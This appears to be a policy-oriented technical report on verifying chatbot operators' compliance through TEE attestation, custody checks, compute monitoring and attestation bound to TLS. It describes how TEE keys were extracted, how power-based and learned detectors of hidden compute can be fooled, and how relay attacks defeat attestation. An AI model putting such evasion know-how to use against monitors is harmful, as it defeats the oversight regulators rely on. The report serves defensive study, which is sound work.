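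In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed the TEE.fail attack. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that they obtained keys from current Intel and AMD systems using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. They also produced an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

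The attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU reports, because verifiers rely on the main processor's report when deciding whether to trust them. Someone who can forge the processor's report can run AI work on an unprotected GPU and present it as protected.

Neither manufacturer plans to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected and says such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position. The Ritual employee's essay adds that new microcode can't repair the weakness, so it will last as long as the hardware.

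AMD has been more flexible about other physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes one that is also out of scope, but AMD released firmware to counter it and identified a bit in the attestation report that verifiers can check.

Software attacks can also expose the keys. In 2026, researchers used software alone to extract the secret seed behind the signing keys of first-generation SEV-SNP processors. Asad and colleagues explain that this seed is enough to forge reports with any firmware version.

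### Requiring recent firmware

Manufacturers can fix many flaws by updating the firmware, so the verifier should set a minimum version and raise it after each important fix.

The minimum firmware number differs between processor families. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an administrator interfere with a protected virtual machine, and gives minimum SEV-SNP firmware numbers of 29 for the EPYC 7003 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 for the 9005 series. A verifier that required only 5 for every series would accept years-old firmware on the older chips. AMD released the fixes in November and December 2025 but didn't publish the notice until April 2026, so a regulator that relied on public notices would have raised its minimum months late.

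AMD's report gives several version numbers, including the firmware version now running, the version used to derive the signing key, and the oldest version to which the machine can return. If the oldest version is below the regulator's minimum, the operator could pass the check and then go back to flawed firmware. The regulator should apply its minimum to all three.

Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't help if the seed has leaked, because a firmware update doesn't replace a secret fused into the chip. A regulator that distrusts the machine's owner should therefore refuse the EPYC 7003 series altogether.

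On Intel machines, the verifier compares the firmware with signed reference data from Intel, but it can easily use old data by accident. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows that fixes for TDX disclosed on 10 February 2026 entered the "early" data that day but will not enter the default data until 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a verifier using the default settings will still rate a machine without those fixes as up to date.

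In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post on Intel's support forum, Scott_R_Intel presents the 12-month gap as a way to give customers more choice. A verifier can request the early data or the data for a particular round of updates. A regulator should request the early data and set its own grace period instead of accepting the default one-year delay.

Intel suggests checking the date of the firmware's security level, whether the firmware is up to date, and which security advisories apply. For the example rule, the regulator could remove the seven-day grace period if an advisory describes a flaw that lets the operator read protected memory or forge reports.

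Once Intel stops servicing a processor, it no longer assesses the processor for vulnerabilities. After the next round of updates, the processor stops passing attestation, whatever its owner does. A hospital buying its own server should first check when Intel will stop servicing the processor.

### Revoking keys

The verifier should download the manufacturer's list of revoked certificates itself and reject the report if it can't get a recent copy, since the operator might supply an old list that omits its own chip.

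Revoking a leaked key helps only after someone discovers the leak. An operator that has copied its own chip's key has no reason to tell anyone, and the reports it forges with that key look genuine. The regulator can look for indirect signs, such as one chip appearing to run in two places at once or answering more questions than it could handle.

A regulator that keeps a register of chips needs to know which chip signed each report. AMD's usual signing key is unique to one chip, but Asad and colleagues describe an alternative for cloud providers that don't want to reveal which chip a customer is using. Both keys show that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, but the regulator should insist on the chip-specific one.

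### Past reports after a key leak

A leaked key also casts doubt on reports that the regulator has already accepted. AMD's report has no date field, and a nonce proves freshness only to the verifier that chose it. Someone with a stolen key can therefore sign a report today and claim it is a year old. The regulator should record each report in a tamper-evident log on the day it arrives.

Suppose inspectors seal a new server in January, find the seals intact on 1 March and find them broken on 1 June:

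- Reports logged before 1 March still count, as long as the seals are reliable.
- Reports logged between 1 March and 1 June are doubtful, because nobody knows when the key was copied.
- A report first shown to anyone after 1 June proves nothing, however old it appears to be.

The same applies to proofs attached to individual answers. If a patient saves a proof that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, the operator could later claim that someone forged it with a leaked key. To prevent this, the rule could require operators to send a hash of every proof to an independent log within a day. If one hardware report covers many answers, the operator would need to log only one hash for the batch.

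A key service can't recover weights that it released in response to a forged report. Changing the encryption key protects only later models, so the developer should treat the released weights as stolen.

The affected chip may be able to get a new identity. On AMD's processors, updating the firmware produces a new signing key, which a thief can't calculate from the old one unless the underlying seed has leaked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that a factory reset on Intel's processors invalidates statements vouching for the old identity. But an untrustworthy person who still has the machine can repeat the attack on the new key, so the regulator should accept the new identity only after the machine has moved somewhere secure.

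### Physical custody and inspection

Updates can't stop every physical attack, so the verifier needs to know who has had physical access to the machine. The Ritual employee's essay treats this as a separate layer of evidence, covering who controls the hardware and whether it is protected from tampering. Neither the measurement nor the chip's signature provides this evidence.

The simplest solution is for a regulator to require chatbot operators to rent servers from an independent cloud provider. Large data centres have guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so to attack a chip there, an operator would probably need help from several of the provider's employees, any of whom might report it. But an insider could still succeed, and a government could secretly order the provider to cooperate.

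Some operators will want to keep their own servers. For them, a regulator could adapt methods from other kinds of inspection:

1. An inspector records the identity of every processor and GPU at installation and puts tamper-evident seals on the machine.
2. The verifier accepts reports only from chips in that register.
3. Cameras outside the operator's control watch the machine.
4. Inspectors make unannounced visits to check the seals and the chips.
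5. If a seal is broken or the camera footage has a gap, the regulator removes the chip from the register.

This would be manageable for a few large data centres but expensive for thousands of hospitals, most of which could use a cloud provider instead. The seals would also need to stay intact during ordinary repairs, or an inspector would have to be there whenever a memory module failed.

Blockchain networks that rely on TEEs faced the same choice after the 2025 attacks. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already had controls on who could join or added them. Secret Network, for example, automatically admits machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud, because Microsoft vouches for them with its signature. Machines elsewhere must be on a whitelist or approved by a vote.

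### Proof of Cloud

If the rule requires an independent host, the verifier needs evidence that the machine is on that host's premises. Otherwise, an operator could run the approved image on a server in its own office and attack the chip there. An ordinary Intel or AMD report wouldn't reveal the server's location.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, add a second signature from the data centre. The method uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip whose certificate comes from the cloud provider:

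1. When the host starts, the TPM records measurements of its firmware and hypervisor.
2. When the confidential virtual machine starts, the Intel processor measures it, and a TPM linked to the host records matching measurements.
3. Software inside the virtual machine ties the two sets of evidence together.
4. The verifier follows one chain of certificates to Intel and another to the cloud provider, and confirms that both sets of evidence came from the same physical machine.

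Without the last check, the operator could combine an Intel report from its own server with a TPM statement from a rented one. Redirecting the user's connection is a separate problem, which the user's device has to detect.

Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud and proved mathematically that it resists this kind of mixing, even if the host's software is malicious. The system doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks comparable registers for software loaded after launch. If the link to the TPM fails, the verifier still has the ordinary Intel report, so the method doesn't weaken the existing evidence.

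AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes flaws that could let an attacker with administrator rights falsify TPM attestation keys. A verifier that uses TPM evidence must therefore also require a minimum TPM firmware version.

Proof of Cloud identifies the company that hosts a machine, whereas the ping checks discussed for US chip exports establish only a maximum distance to the chip. A chatbot regulator usually cares more about the host. But Proof of Cloud depends on the cloud provider being a disinterested third party, and a company that serves its own model from its own cloud would be vouching for itself.

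Other ways to prove custody are less complete. An industry alliance also called Proof of Cloud plans three levels of assurance. Only the first was running when the Ritual employee's essay appeared. At that level, people verify that a provider controls a particular machine, and they have to check each processor individually, which would be slow for a large data centre. The second level would use the method from Rezabek and colleagues, and the third would add continuous monitoring.

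Intel has published a format, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, for a signed statement that a company controls a particular processor. Any hosting company could use it, so operators wouldn't have to rely on a few American cloud providers. The tools for using it weren't available when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent. A regulator should accept such a statement only from an independent host, because a dishonest operator would endorse its own machine.

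### Trusting the manufacturer

Physical custody doesn't protect against the manufacturer. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA each control the root keys that certify their chips. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a false key can produce valid reports for any software without having a chip. A dishonest employee could do this, or a government that pressured the company.

A regulator enforcing a national rule on chatbots can accept this risk, because a manufacturer has little reason to endanger its whole business to help one operator avoid a filter, and the regulator can usually investigate if it does.

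In a treaty between rival states, each side has a different reason to reject the evidence. Suppose the United States and China agree to run only registered models in certain data centres, and all the chips come from American manufacturers. China might fear that the US government could obtain false certificates and hide forbidden work, while the United States might fear that China had extracted keys from the chips in its own data centres. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country is probably unacceptable.

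The treaty could require two signatures on every report, one from a security chip made by each side, so that a forger would need to compromise both chips. However, the host country would still have physical access to both, so the treaty would also need inspectors.

Inspectors could also visit the factories that make the chips. This would help the two governments, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors instead of the manufacturer.

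Open chip designs are another partial solution. Gloria Z names OpenTitan and Caliptra among the established projects that publish designs for security hardware, and some commercial products, such as Chromebooks, already include open designs. Anyone can search a published design for back doors and mistakes. Companies in different countries could also make chips from the same design, which would reduce dependence on any one of them.

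Even if a security chip's design is published, the factory could add a hidden circuit or keep copies of the keys. An open security chip can also sit beside a processor and a GPU whose designs are secret, and a flaw in either could expose the protected software.

Some researchers hope to avoid stored keys by deriving each chip's key from tiny physical variations in its silicon. Probing the chip would tend to destroy these variations, so the method could help against physical attacks and against manufacturers that keep copies of the keys. One project in the Trustless TEE Initiative, which is developing open hardware of this kind, is expected to take four years, so a regulator writing a rule in 2026 can't rely on it.

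### Can manufacturers fix these problems?

Gloria Z argues that TEEs have many security problems but that these can be fixed. On this view, years of testing and more transparent designs could make the hardware trustworthy, and commercial demand for private AI would pay for much of the work. AI could also speed up the search for flaws, although it would help attackers too. Gloria Z still considers the manufacturers' control of the keys the biggest unanswered question.

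The opposing view is that TEEs are unsuitable whenever an adversary owns the machine. Researchers who attacked older Intel processors in 2025 advised networks to restrict who can add a trusted machine, even if the machine's report looks good. The manufacturers' policies support this view, since they don't cover the attacks a hostile owner is best placed to carry out.

The optimistic view is convincing about firmware flaws and about future chips. It is much less convincing about machines already in data centres, because nobody can update away the weakness behind TEE.fail. A rule that takes effect next year has to work with those machines, so its writers should ask who holds them:

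| Setting | Value of a valid report | What else the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| An operator rents from an independent cloud provider | Strong evidence | Recent firmware, revocation checks and proof of the host |
| A hospital runs a licensed model on its own server | Good evidence if the hospital has little reason to cheat | A chip register, seals and occasional visits |
| A developer serves its own model from its own data centre | Supporting evidence | Independent cameras and frequent inspections |
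| A state hosts chips covered by a treaty with a rival | Weak evidence by itself | Inspectors from both sides, and evidence that doesn't depend on the chips |

Even in the developer's own data centre, attestation makes cheating harder to excuse. Without it, an engineer could turn off a filter by changing a setting, and the company could call this a mistake. To defeat attestation, someone would have to buy equipment, open a server and forge reports, and the company would depend on everyone involved to keep quiet about a deliberate fraud.

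## Finding computing that never reports

An inspector can confirm that every attestation report from a data centre is genuine and still miss a chatbot with no filter, because the machine running the chatbot may never send a report. That machine could be a separate server, or a second virtual machine on a server that passes the check. The first virtual machine can't reveal the second, because its launch measurement covers only its memory and its isolation prevents it from detecting what else is running on the chip.

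A regulator could require every chip in its register to report. This would expose a registered chip that never reported, but a chip that reports on time can still do other work.

### How much a hidden 1% can do

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second. The operator declares only approved work but uses 1% of the capacity for something else. That could mean 100 hidden GPUs, or about 14 minutes a day on every GPU:

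$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.01 = 10^{17} \text{ operations per second}$$

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}} = 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}$$

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. The $10^{24}$ figure is the "Strict Threshold" in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban training runs above it. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations. The draft would also ban further training of existing models above $10^{23}$ operations, which the hidden GPUs would reach in under 12 days.

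These times assume that the GPUs run at full speed. If they averaged 40% of it, reaching the Strict Threshold would take 289 days.

A chatbot rule has no comparable threshold. A hundred hidden GPUs could serve unfiltered answers from the first day, so a chatbot regulator may need to find smaller amounts of hidden computing than a treaty inspector would.

### Counting operations

Cloud providers already record what their customers rent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using these records to calculate each customer's total:

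$$C = F \times u \times t \times N$$

Here $F$ is the chip's peak speed, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the customer used, $t$ is the active time in seconds and $N$ is the number of chips. Customers could stay under a limit by splitting their work among several providers, so providers would have to share information. The records also omit machines that companies run for themselves, and a provider could falsify records of its own use.

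Measuring computation on the chip itself would cover those machines too. NVIDIA's H100 has counters for operations and memory traffic, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware could interfere with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Detailed counters can also weaken the privacy that TEEs are meant to provide. Gloria Z points to the CounterSEVeillance attack, which used such counters to extract secrets from protected programs.

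### Measuring power

An inspector can measure a GPU's power without trusting anything inside it. But the same amount of energy can pay for very different amounts of computing:

$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$$

The meter measures only the total energy, $E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$, where $C_d$ and $C_h$ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, $r_d$ and $r_h$ are the energy each operation takes, and $E_0$ is overhead. On an NVIDIA A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two depending on the numbers being multiplied, even within a single number format. An operator can therefore run the declared work on numbers that take little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

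Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested whether a power meter can reveal undeclared work on a GPU. With declared work taking up about 22% of the GPU's capacity, they hid additional work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the energy the declared work alone could have used. They calculated that, in the worst case, a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

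The limit falls to 34% if the inspector reruns the declared work on trusted hardware and also knows the operator's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet determine. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the GPU's overhead reduce the limit to 5.9%, still almost six times the hidden share in Gloria Z's example. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the calculation to many GPUs.

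The pattern of the current is more informative than total energy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to an H200's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector that learned only from permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

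The detector depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, detection of one disguised run fell from 100% to zero, with no increase in false alarms that might have warned the inspector. Inspectors therefore need to watch the operator make the recordings and later test the detector with disguised training of their own.

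The experiment used one GPU and a small model with 168 million parameters, while a commercial operator would have many more kinds of work to record. The method also seems better suited to finding secret training than to enforcing the example rule, because a second copy of the registered chatbot with its filter off might look just like the declared one.

### Challenging the memory

An inspector can also check what is in a GPU's memory by requesting a calculation that the GPU can finish quickly only if it already holds certain data. If an operator claims that a GPU holds the registered model, the calculation could use randomly chosen parts of the weights. Fetching them from elsewhere would delay the result.

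*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that doesn't rely on trusted hardware. It places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and, at unpredictable times, requests a hash that depends on the data and a fresh nonce. Other tests send the GPU puzzles and time the solutions. Running a language model with 7 billion parameters on the same GPU delayed the solutions more than running one with 1.1 billion, so timing can reveal competing work. The paper describes these signals as heuristic indicators rather than proofs.

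Showing that one model is in memory doesn't rule out that something else is there too. To rule that out, the inspector would have to fill all the memory with random data and then check samples of it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by MIRI's Cankaya, estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. The process would erase anything hidden there, but the operator couldn't serve users while it ran.

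### Recomputing samples and tapping the network

To check declared work, an inspector can rerun a random sample and compare the results. If a fraction $p$ of the declarations are false, the chance that $n$ checks find at least one is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of declarations are false, an inspector who makes 300 checks has a 95% chance of finding a false one. If 0.1% are false, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The size of the data centre doesn't change these numbers.

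Recomputation by itself can't find work that nobody declared, because that work isn't in the sample. Cankaya's system therefore takes its samples from everything that enters or leaves a group of servers:

1. The operator puts the servers inside a guarded perimeter. Their only connections to the outside pass through network taps, which copy the traffic.
2. The taps hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. The operator receives the same hashes and confirms that nothing else has leaked out.
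3. The operator keeps the original traffic and lists which work produced it.
4. The inspector later picks hashes at random. The operator supplies the matching traffic to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
5. At least three computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the work.
6. If all the clusters agree, they release a minimal result, such as confirmation that the sample complied.

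The clusters must reproduce the original answers exactly, even though AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the arithmetic. The operator therefore has to record details such as the chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact recomputation with a 4-billion-parameter model.

Hidden work could still run inside the perimeter, but the operator would have to get the results out. Cankaya proposes shielding and jamming to keep leaks through radio signals or power lines below the kilobit-per-second range. At one kilobit per second, copying out a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25 years. But the same leak could carry about 20 words of plain text per second, enough to serve a few users of a hidden chatbot.

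The system's design is still a working draft. Commercial network taps exist, but nobody has built the hardened device Cankaya wants for removing covert signals from traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a more detailed design for the taps, but doesn't address undeclared data centres.

### What each side has to trust

With TEEs, the inspector and the operator must both trust the same manufacturer's chips and signing keys. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to do that. In Cankaya's system, each side needs to trust only its own chips and some simple optical parts, such as fibre splitters, that both sides can examine.

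In exchange, both sides depend heavily on guards, cameras and inspections. The operator also must let a rival's computers process its secrets inside its own building and rely on the isolation to prevent leaks. TEEs avoid this and can report to a regulator anywhere. But when the operator owns the machines, TEEs need physical protection too, so Cankaya's system is less demanding by comparison. It seems suitable for a treaty, but excessive for a national rule on chatbots.

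Neither approach can find a secret data centre. To find one, Baker and colleagues suggest national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, with satellite images as a supplement. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

| Method | What it can find | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Large amounts of rented computing | In commercial use |
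| Meters on the chip | Undeclared operations on that chip | No working prototype of a secure meter |
| Power measurement | Unusual activity on a known machine | Usable for rough checks; finer methods tested on single GPUs |
| Memory challenges | Missing data or competing work | Research prototype |
| Network taps and recomputation | Undeclared traffic from a guarded group of servers | Design stage; some parts tested or on sale |
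| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden data centres | Available, with uncertain effectiveness |

A chatbot regulator could start with a chip register, billing records and protection for whistleblowers. These would make a large hidden service harder to run, though they wouldn't rule out a hidden 1%.

### Models on a user's own computer

Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can run it without asking anyone for a key. The example rule applies to public chatbots, so a person using the model privately doesn't have to report to the regulator either.

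The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. On an index of general capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Public benchmarks may understate the lag, however. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that it is four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

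These models can do valuable work, and some of it is dangerous. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same programming and agent tasks as leading closed models (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. In another test that month, GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

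The strongest open models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each, while a top gaming GPU has 32 gigabytes of memory. But smaller models are useful too. Epoch AI estimated in an older analysis that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that match the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The practical lag might be longer because developers often tune small models for benchmarks.

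It is much harder to know how many people run models locally, because nobody receives a record of it. Gomes reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. This shows that local models are easy to get, but not how often people choose them over a hosted chatbot.

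### Do hardware controls reduce use or move it?

Large AI services need many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the case for controlling these chips, which is that computing can be detected, measured and withheld. That remains true when a model's weights are public.

MIRI's draft treaty accepts that governments can't stop people from using weights already released and instead limits large-scale retraining. That could slow the development of stronger models, but it wouldn't protect existing safeguards, because removing them takes too little retraining to reach the limit.

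Gomes warns that restrictions can push people towards unsupervised services, citing a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA GPUs. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions failed to reduce overall use. To show that, researchers would need to compare use with and without a restriction.

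How many users switch to local models probably depends on what the rule requires of them. Few people would set up a local model to avoid a filter they rarely notice, but more might do so to avoid showing identification. Someone determined to get forbidden instructions has the strongest reason to switch, so a filter on hosted chatbots protects ordinary users better than it stops deliberate misuse.

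A company that offers an open-weight model to the public still has to follow the example rule. The regulator can't withhold the weights, but it could require cloud providers to refuse service to companies without valid attestation reports. For private use, the best time to require safety tests is before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

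## Getting the proof to the user's device

A valid attestation report protects users only if their devices or someone they trust has checked it. Otherwise, an operator could show the regulator a compliant server and send the public's prompts to a different one. Getting the proof to users therefore begins with the client, the app or web page that sends the prompt.

### What the client checks before sending a prompt

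Several private AI services already have the user's device check the server, mainly to show that the operator can't read people's messages. The details differ, but a thorough client would verify the attestation report, compare the measurement with a public log of released software, and encrypt the prompt to the key named in the report. If any check fails, the client should send nothing.

### Four private AI services

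Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that WhatsApp's app runs these checks automatically. The app contains AMD's root key, minimum firmware versions and the public key of Cloudflare, which keeps the log, so a dishonest server can't substitute its own values. The server creates a new key pair for each connection request. It also sends a signed list of withdrawn software, which Meta publishes every three hours and which expires after 24 hours.

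Researchers Meta considers eligible can inspect the programs, but the models and system prompts stay private. The log has separate entries for the thresholds used in "integrity checks". A similar entry for a chatbot's filter would show whether the operator had changed its blocking score, but an auditor would need to see the score to judge whether it was sensible.

Data can leave the TEE even after a successful check. If WhatsApp's model needs current information, it can send up to five search queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters, to Meta's ordinary servers in plain text. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off.

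Tinfoil publishes its serving code. According to Tinfoil, the client compares the server's measurement with a public log and checks that the encrypted connection uses the key named in the attestation report. The client checks only the first machine, which then checks the one that runs the model. The log also fixes the model's weights, so Tinfoil can't secretly swap the model.

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple described in 2024, the user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release for researchers to inspect. Apple also designed the servers' chips, so users had to trust one company for both the hardware and the software.

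Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, also has the user's device verify the server's attestation before sending data. It runs models on Google's own AI chips, so users again depend on the operator for much of the hardware. This dependence is a bigger problem for enforcing a usage rule than for keeping data private from outsiders, because the operator is the party most likely to break the rule.

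### Letting auditors reuse the check

Gloria Z observes that auditors need much the same check as these clients. The attestation report, the manufacturer's certificates and the log contain nothing specific to one user, so a regulator could run the same checking program from its own office, without visiting the data centre or reading anyone's conversations.

Some services already make this easy. Tinfoil lets people download the evidence and check it offline. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, attaches an attestation certificate to every answer from its encrypted service. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the customer's software can check this certificate. The customer could presumably also pass it to an auditor.

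WhatsApp users can export a record of their requests with the attestation evidence, but the feature is off by default and the record includes the messages they sent for processing. A regulator that wanted evidence from real users would have to recruit volunteers and let them remove their messages from the record.

WhatsApp's design also makes it harder for Meta to treat an inspector differently from the public. The app proves that it is a genuine WhatsApp client without identifying the user, and another company relays the connection to hide the user's IP address. Meta says this prevents it from directing a particular user to a particular server. If a regulator's test phone connects in the same way, Meta shouldn't be able to reserve a compliant server for it.

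Outsiders have begun to run such checks. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes a public dashboard by Andrew Miller that tests about twenty private AI providers every day and compares their attestations with their claims. Bednar also audited Venice, a service that passes encrypted prompts to other companies' attested machines, and found that the measurements didn't cover the serving software or the model's weights, and that the settings allowed error logs that could expose parts of failed requests.

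An auditor who checked only the signature on Venice's report would have missed these problems. Nor can such checks find hidden machines.

### Making sure the report belongs to the connection

In a relay attack, the user's app checks a genuine report but still sends its prompt to the wrong machine. Suppose an attacker runs a server that poses as a chatbot. When the app sends a nonce, the attacker forwards it to a genuine attested server and passes the report back. The report is fresh and valid, but the app's connection ends at the attacker's machine.

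To prevent it, the report has to identify the connection. Most web connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which begins with a "handshake" in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Many attestation systems send the report during this handshake.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of seven ways to link the report to the connection. The inputs were two kinds of nonce from the client, the server's public key, and a value calculated from the client's first message. Four of the designs used one input each, and the other three used combinations.

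The researchers modelled each design in ProVerif, a program that searches for ways to attack a protocol. They tested whether the client and the genuine server must share the same secret whenever they use the same report $r$:

$$\text{Client}(r, x) \land \text{Server}(r, y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

Here $x$ is the secret for the connection on which the client accepts the report, and $y$ is the secret for the connection on which the server issued it. In a relay attack, the attacker has separate connections to the client and the server, so $x$ and $y$ differ.

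TLS produces several secrets, and the researchers tested three: the first shared secret, a key that protects the rest of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the user's data. Three of the seven designs passed the test for the first secret, but none passed for either key, so all seven were open to relay attacks. Their own improvement also protected the handshake key, but the researchers doubt that a report sent only during the handshake can be linked to the key that encrypts the user's data without further assumptions.

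#### How serious the flaw is

Relay attacks are much harder when the report contains the server's public key instead of only a nonce. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) shows that with only a nonce, the attacker just has to forward messages, while with the public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key.

NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, published in March 2026 in the US government's database of security flaws, describes the second kind of attack in one product, Cocos AI. According to the entry, an attacker could steal the temporary key through physical access or by exploiting information that leaks from the processor. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and no patch was available at the time.

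Sardar and colleagues also list Meta's system as vulnerable. Trail of Bits explains that, after the security review of WhatsApp's system, Meta began including in the report a random number (a nonce) from the start of each connection. Sardar and colleagues classify this as a design that uses only a nonce, but according to Meta's October paper, the signed report also covers the server's public key.

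If Meta's description is right, an attacker would need to do more than forward the nonce. They would have to steal a private key that the server had created for that connection, which would be difficult but isn't ruled out. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a March summary of the research, lists the same combination of nonce and public key among the vulnerable designs, with the caveat that designs using the public key fail if the private key leaks.

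Meta does consider theft of the private key in its paper. It argues that a fresh nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, but this doesn't address an attacker who relays a new one. The researchers' timeline, which runs to early September, records acknowledgements from the suppliers Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys, but none from Meta.

The earlier review by Trail of Bits didn't find the relay attack. According to Sardar, the reviewers confirmed that they hadn't used formal methods to analyze the protocol mathematically. A regulator approving a client should ask for this analysis as well as a code review.

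#### Possible fixes

One solution is to finish the handshake first and send the report afterwards. In slides for an IETF meeting, Usama and Tiru (2026) propose putting this value into the report:

$$d = H(k \,\|\, e)$$

Here $k$ is the server's public key and $e$ is a value that both ends calculate from the connection's secrets. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different secrets, so the client calculates a different $e$ and rejects the report. The app must not send the prompt until this check is complete. In September, Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake.

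Another design requires no changes to the serving program. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts a hash of the server's one-time contribution to the key exchange into the report. The client checks this hash against the contribution it received, so an attacker who substituted their own would fail the check. However, the contribution is public, and Sardar and colleagues object to another recent design because its link to the connection doesn't include a shared secret. It would be sensible for independent researchers to test this design against the same attacks.

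*TEE Anchor* (2026) makes a more optimistic case for sending the report during the handshake. It argues that including the server's certificate makes relay attacks harder, and that proof of who owns the machine can rule out places where someone could physically steal the key. That helps against a rogue host, but NIST's description also includes ways to steal keys without opening the machine.

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) group is working on a standard. Its charter, in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a protocol that links attestation to a TLS connection, with formal analysis alongside the design work. By October 2026, the group had adopted only a document on use cases, according to the IETF's list of its drafts. Proposals to send the report during the handshake were still competing with proposals to send it afterward.

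Sardar is a co-author of the proposal to send attestation after the handshake, so he has a stake in the outcome. But the models are public, and the researchers cite IETF participants who reproduced the attacks. An earlier proposal for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn in July.

Even a good standard would protect only one connection at a time. According to an IETF draft on attesting workloads, that protection doesn't extend to a server behind the point where the TLS connection ends. In Tinfoil's service, the client therefore relies on the first machine to check the next. Bednar found that Venice's first machine recorded the result of this check but continued even if the check failed. A rule should require every machine in the chain to refuse the prompt when the next machine fails its check.

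### Web pages that check themselves

A website's operator controls any green badge the site shows, so a dishonest operator could display one without running any check. The badge can still make users think that their browser has checked the server.

Cohere's web app shows a green shield with details of the hardware and software, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* calls this view "informational, not the security boundary". The view does not prove which machine handled a particular request.

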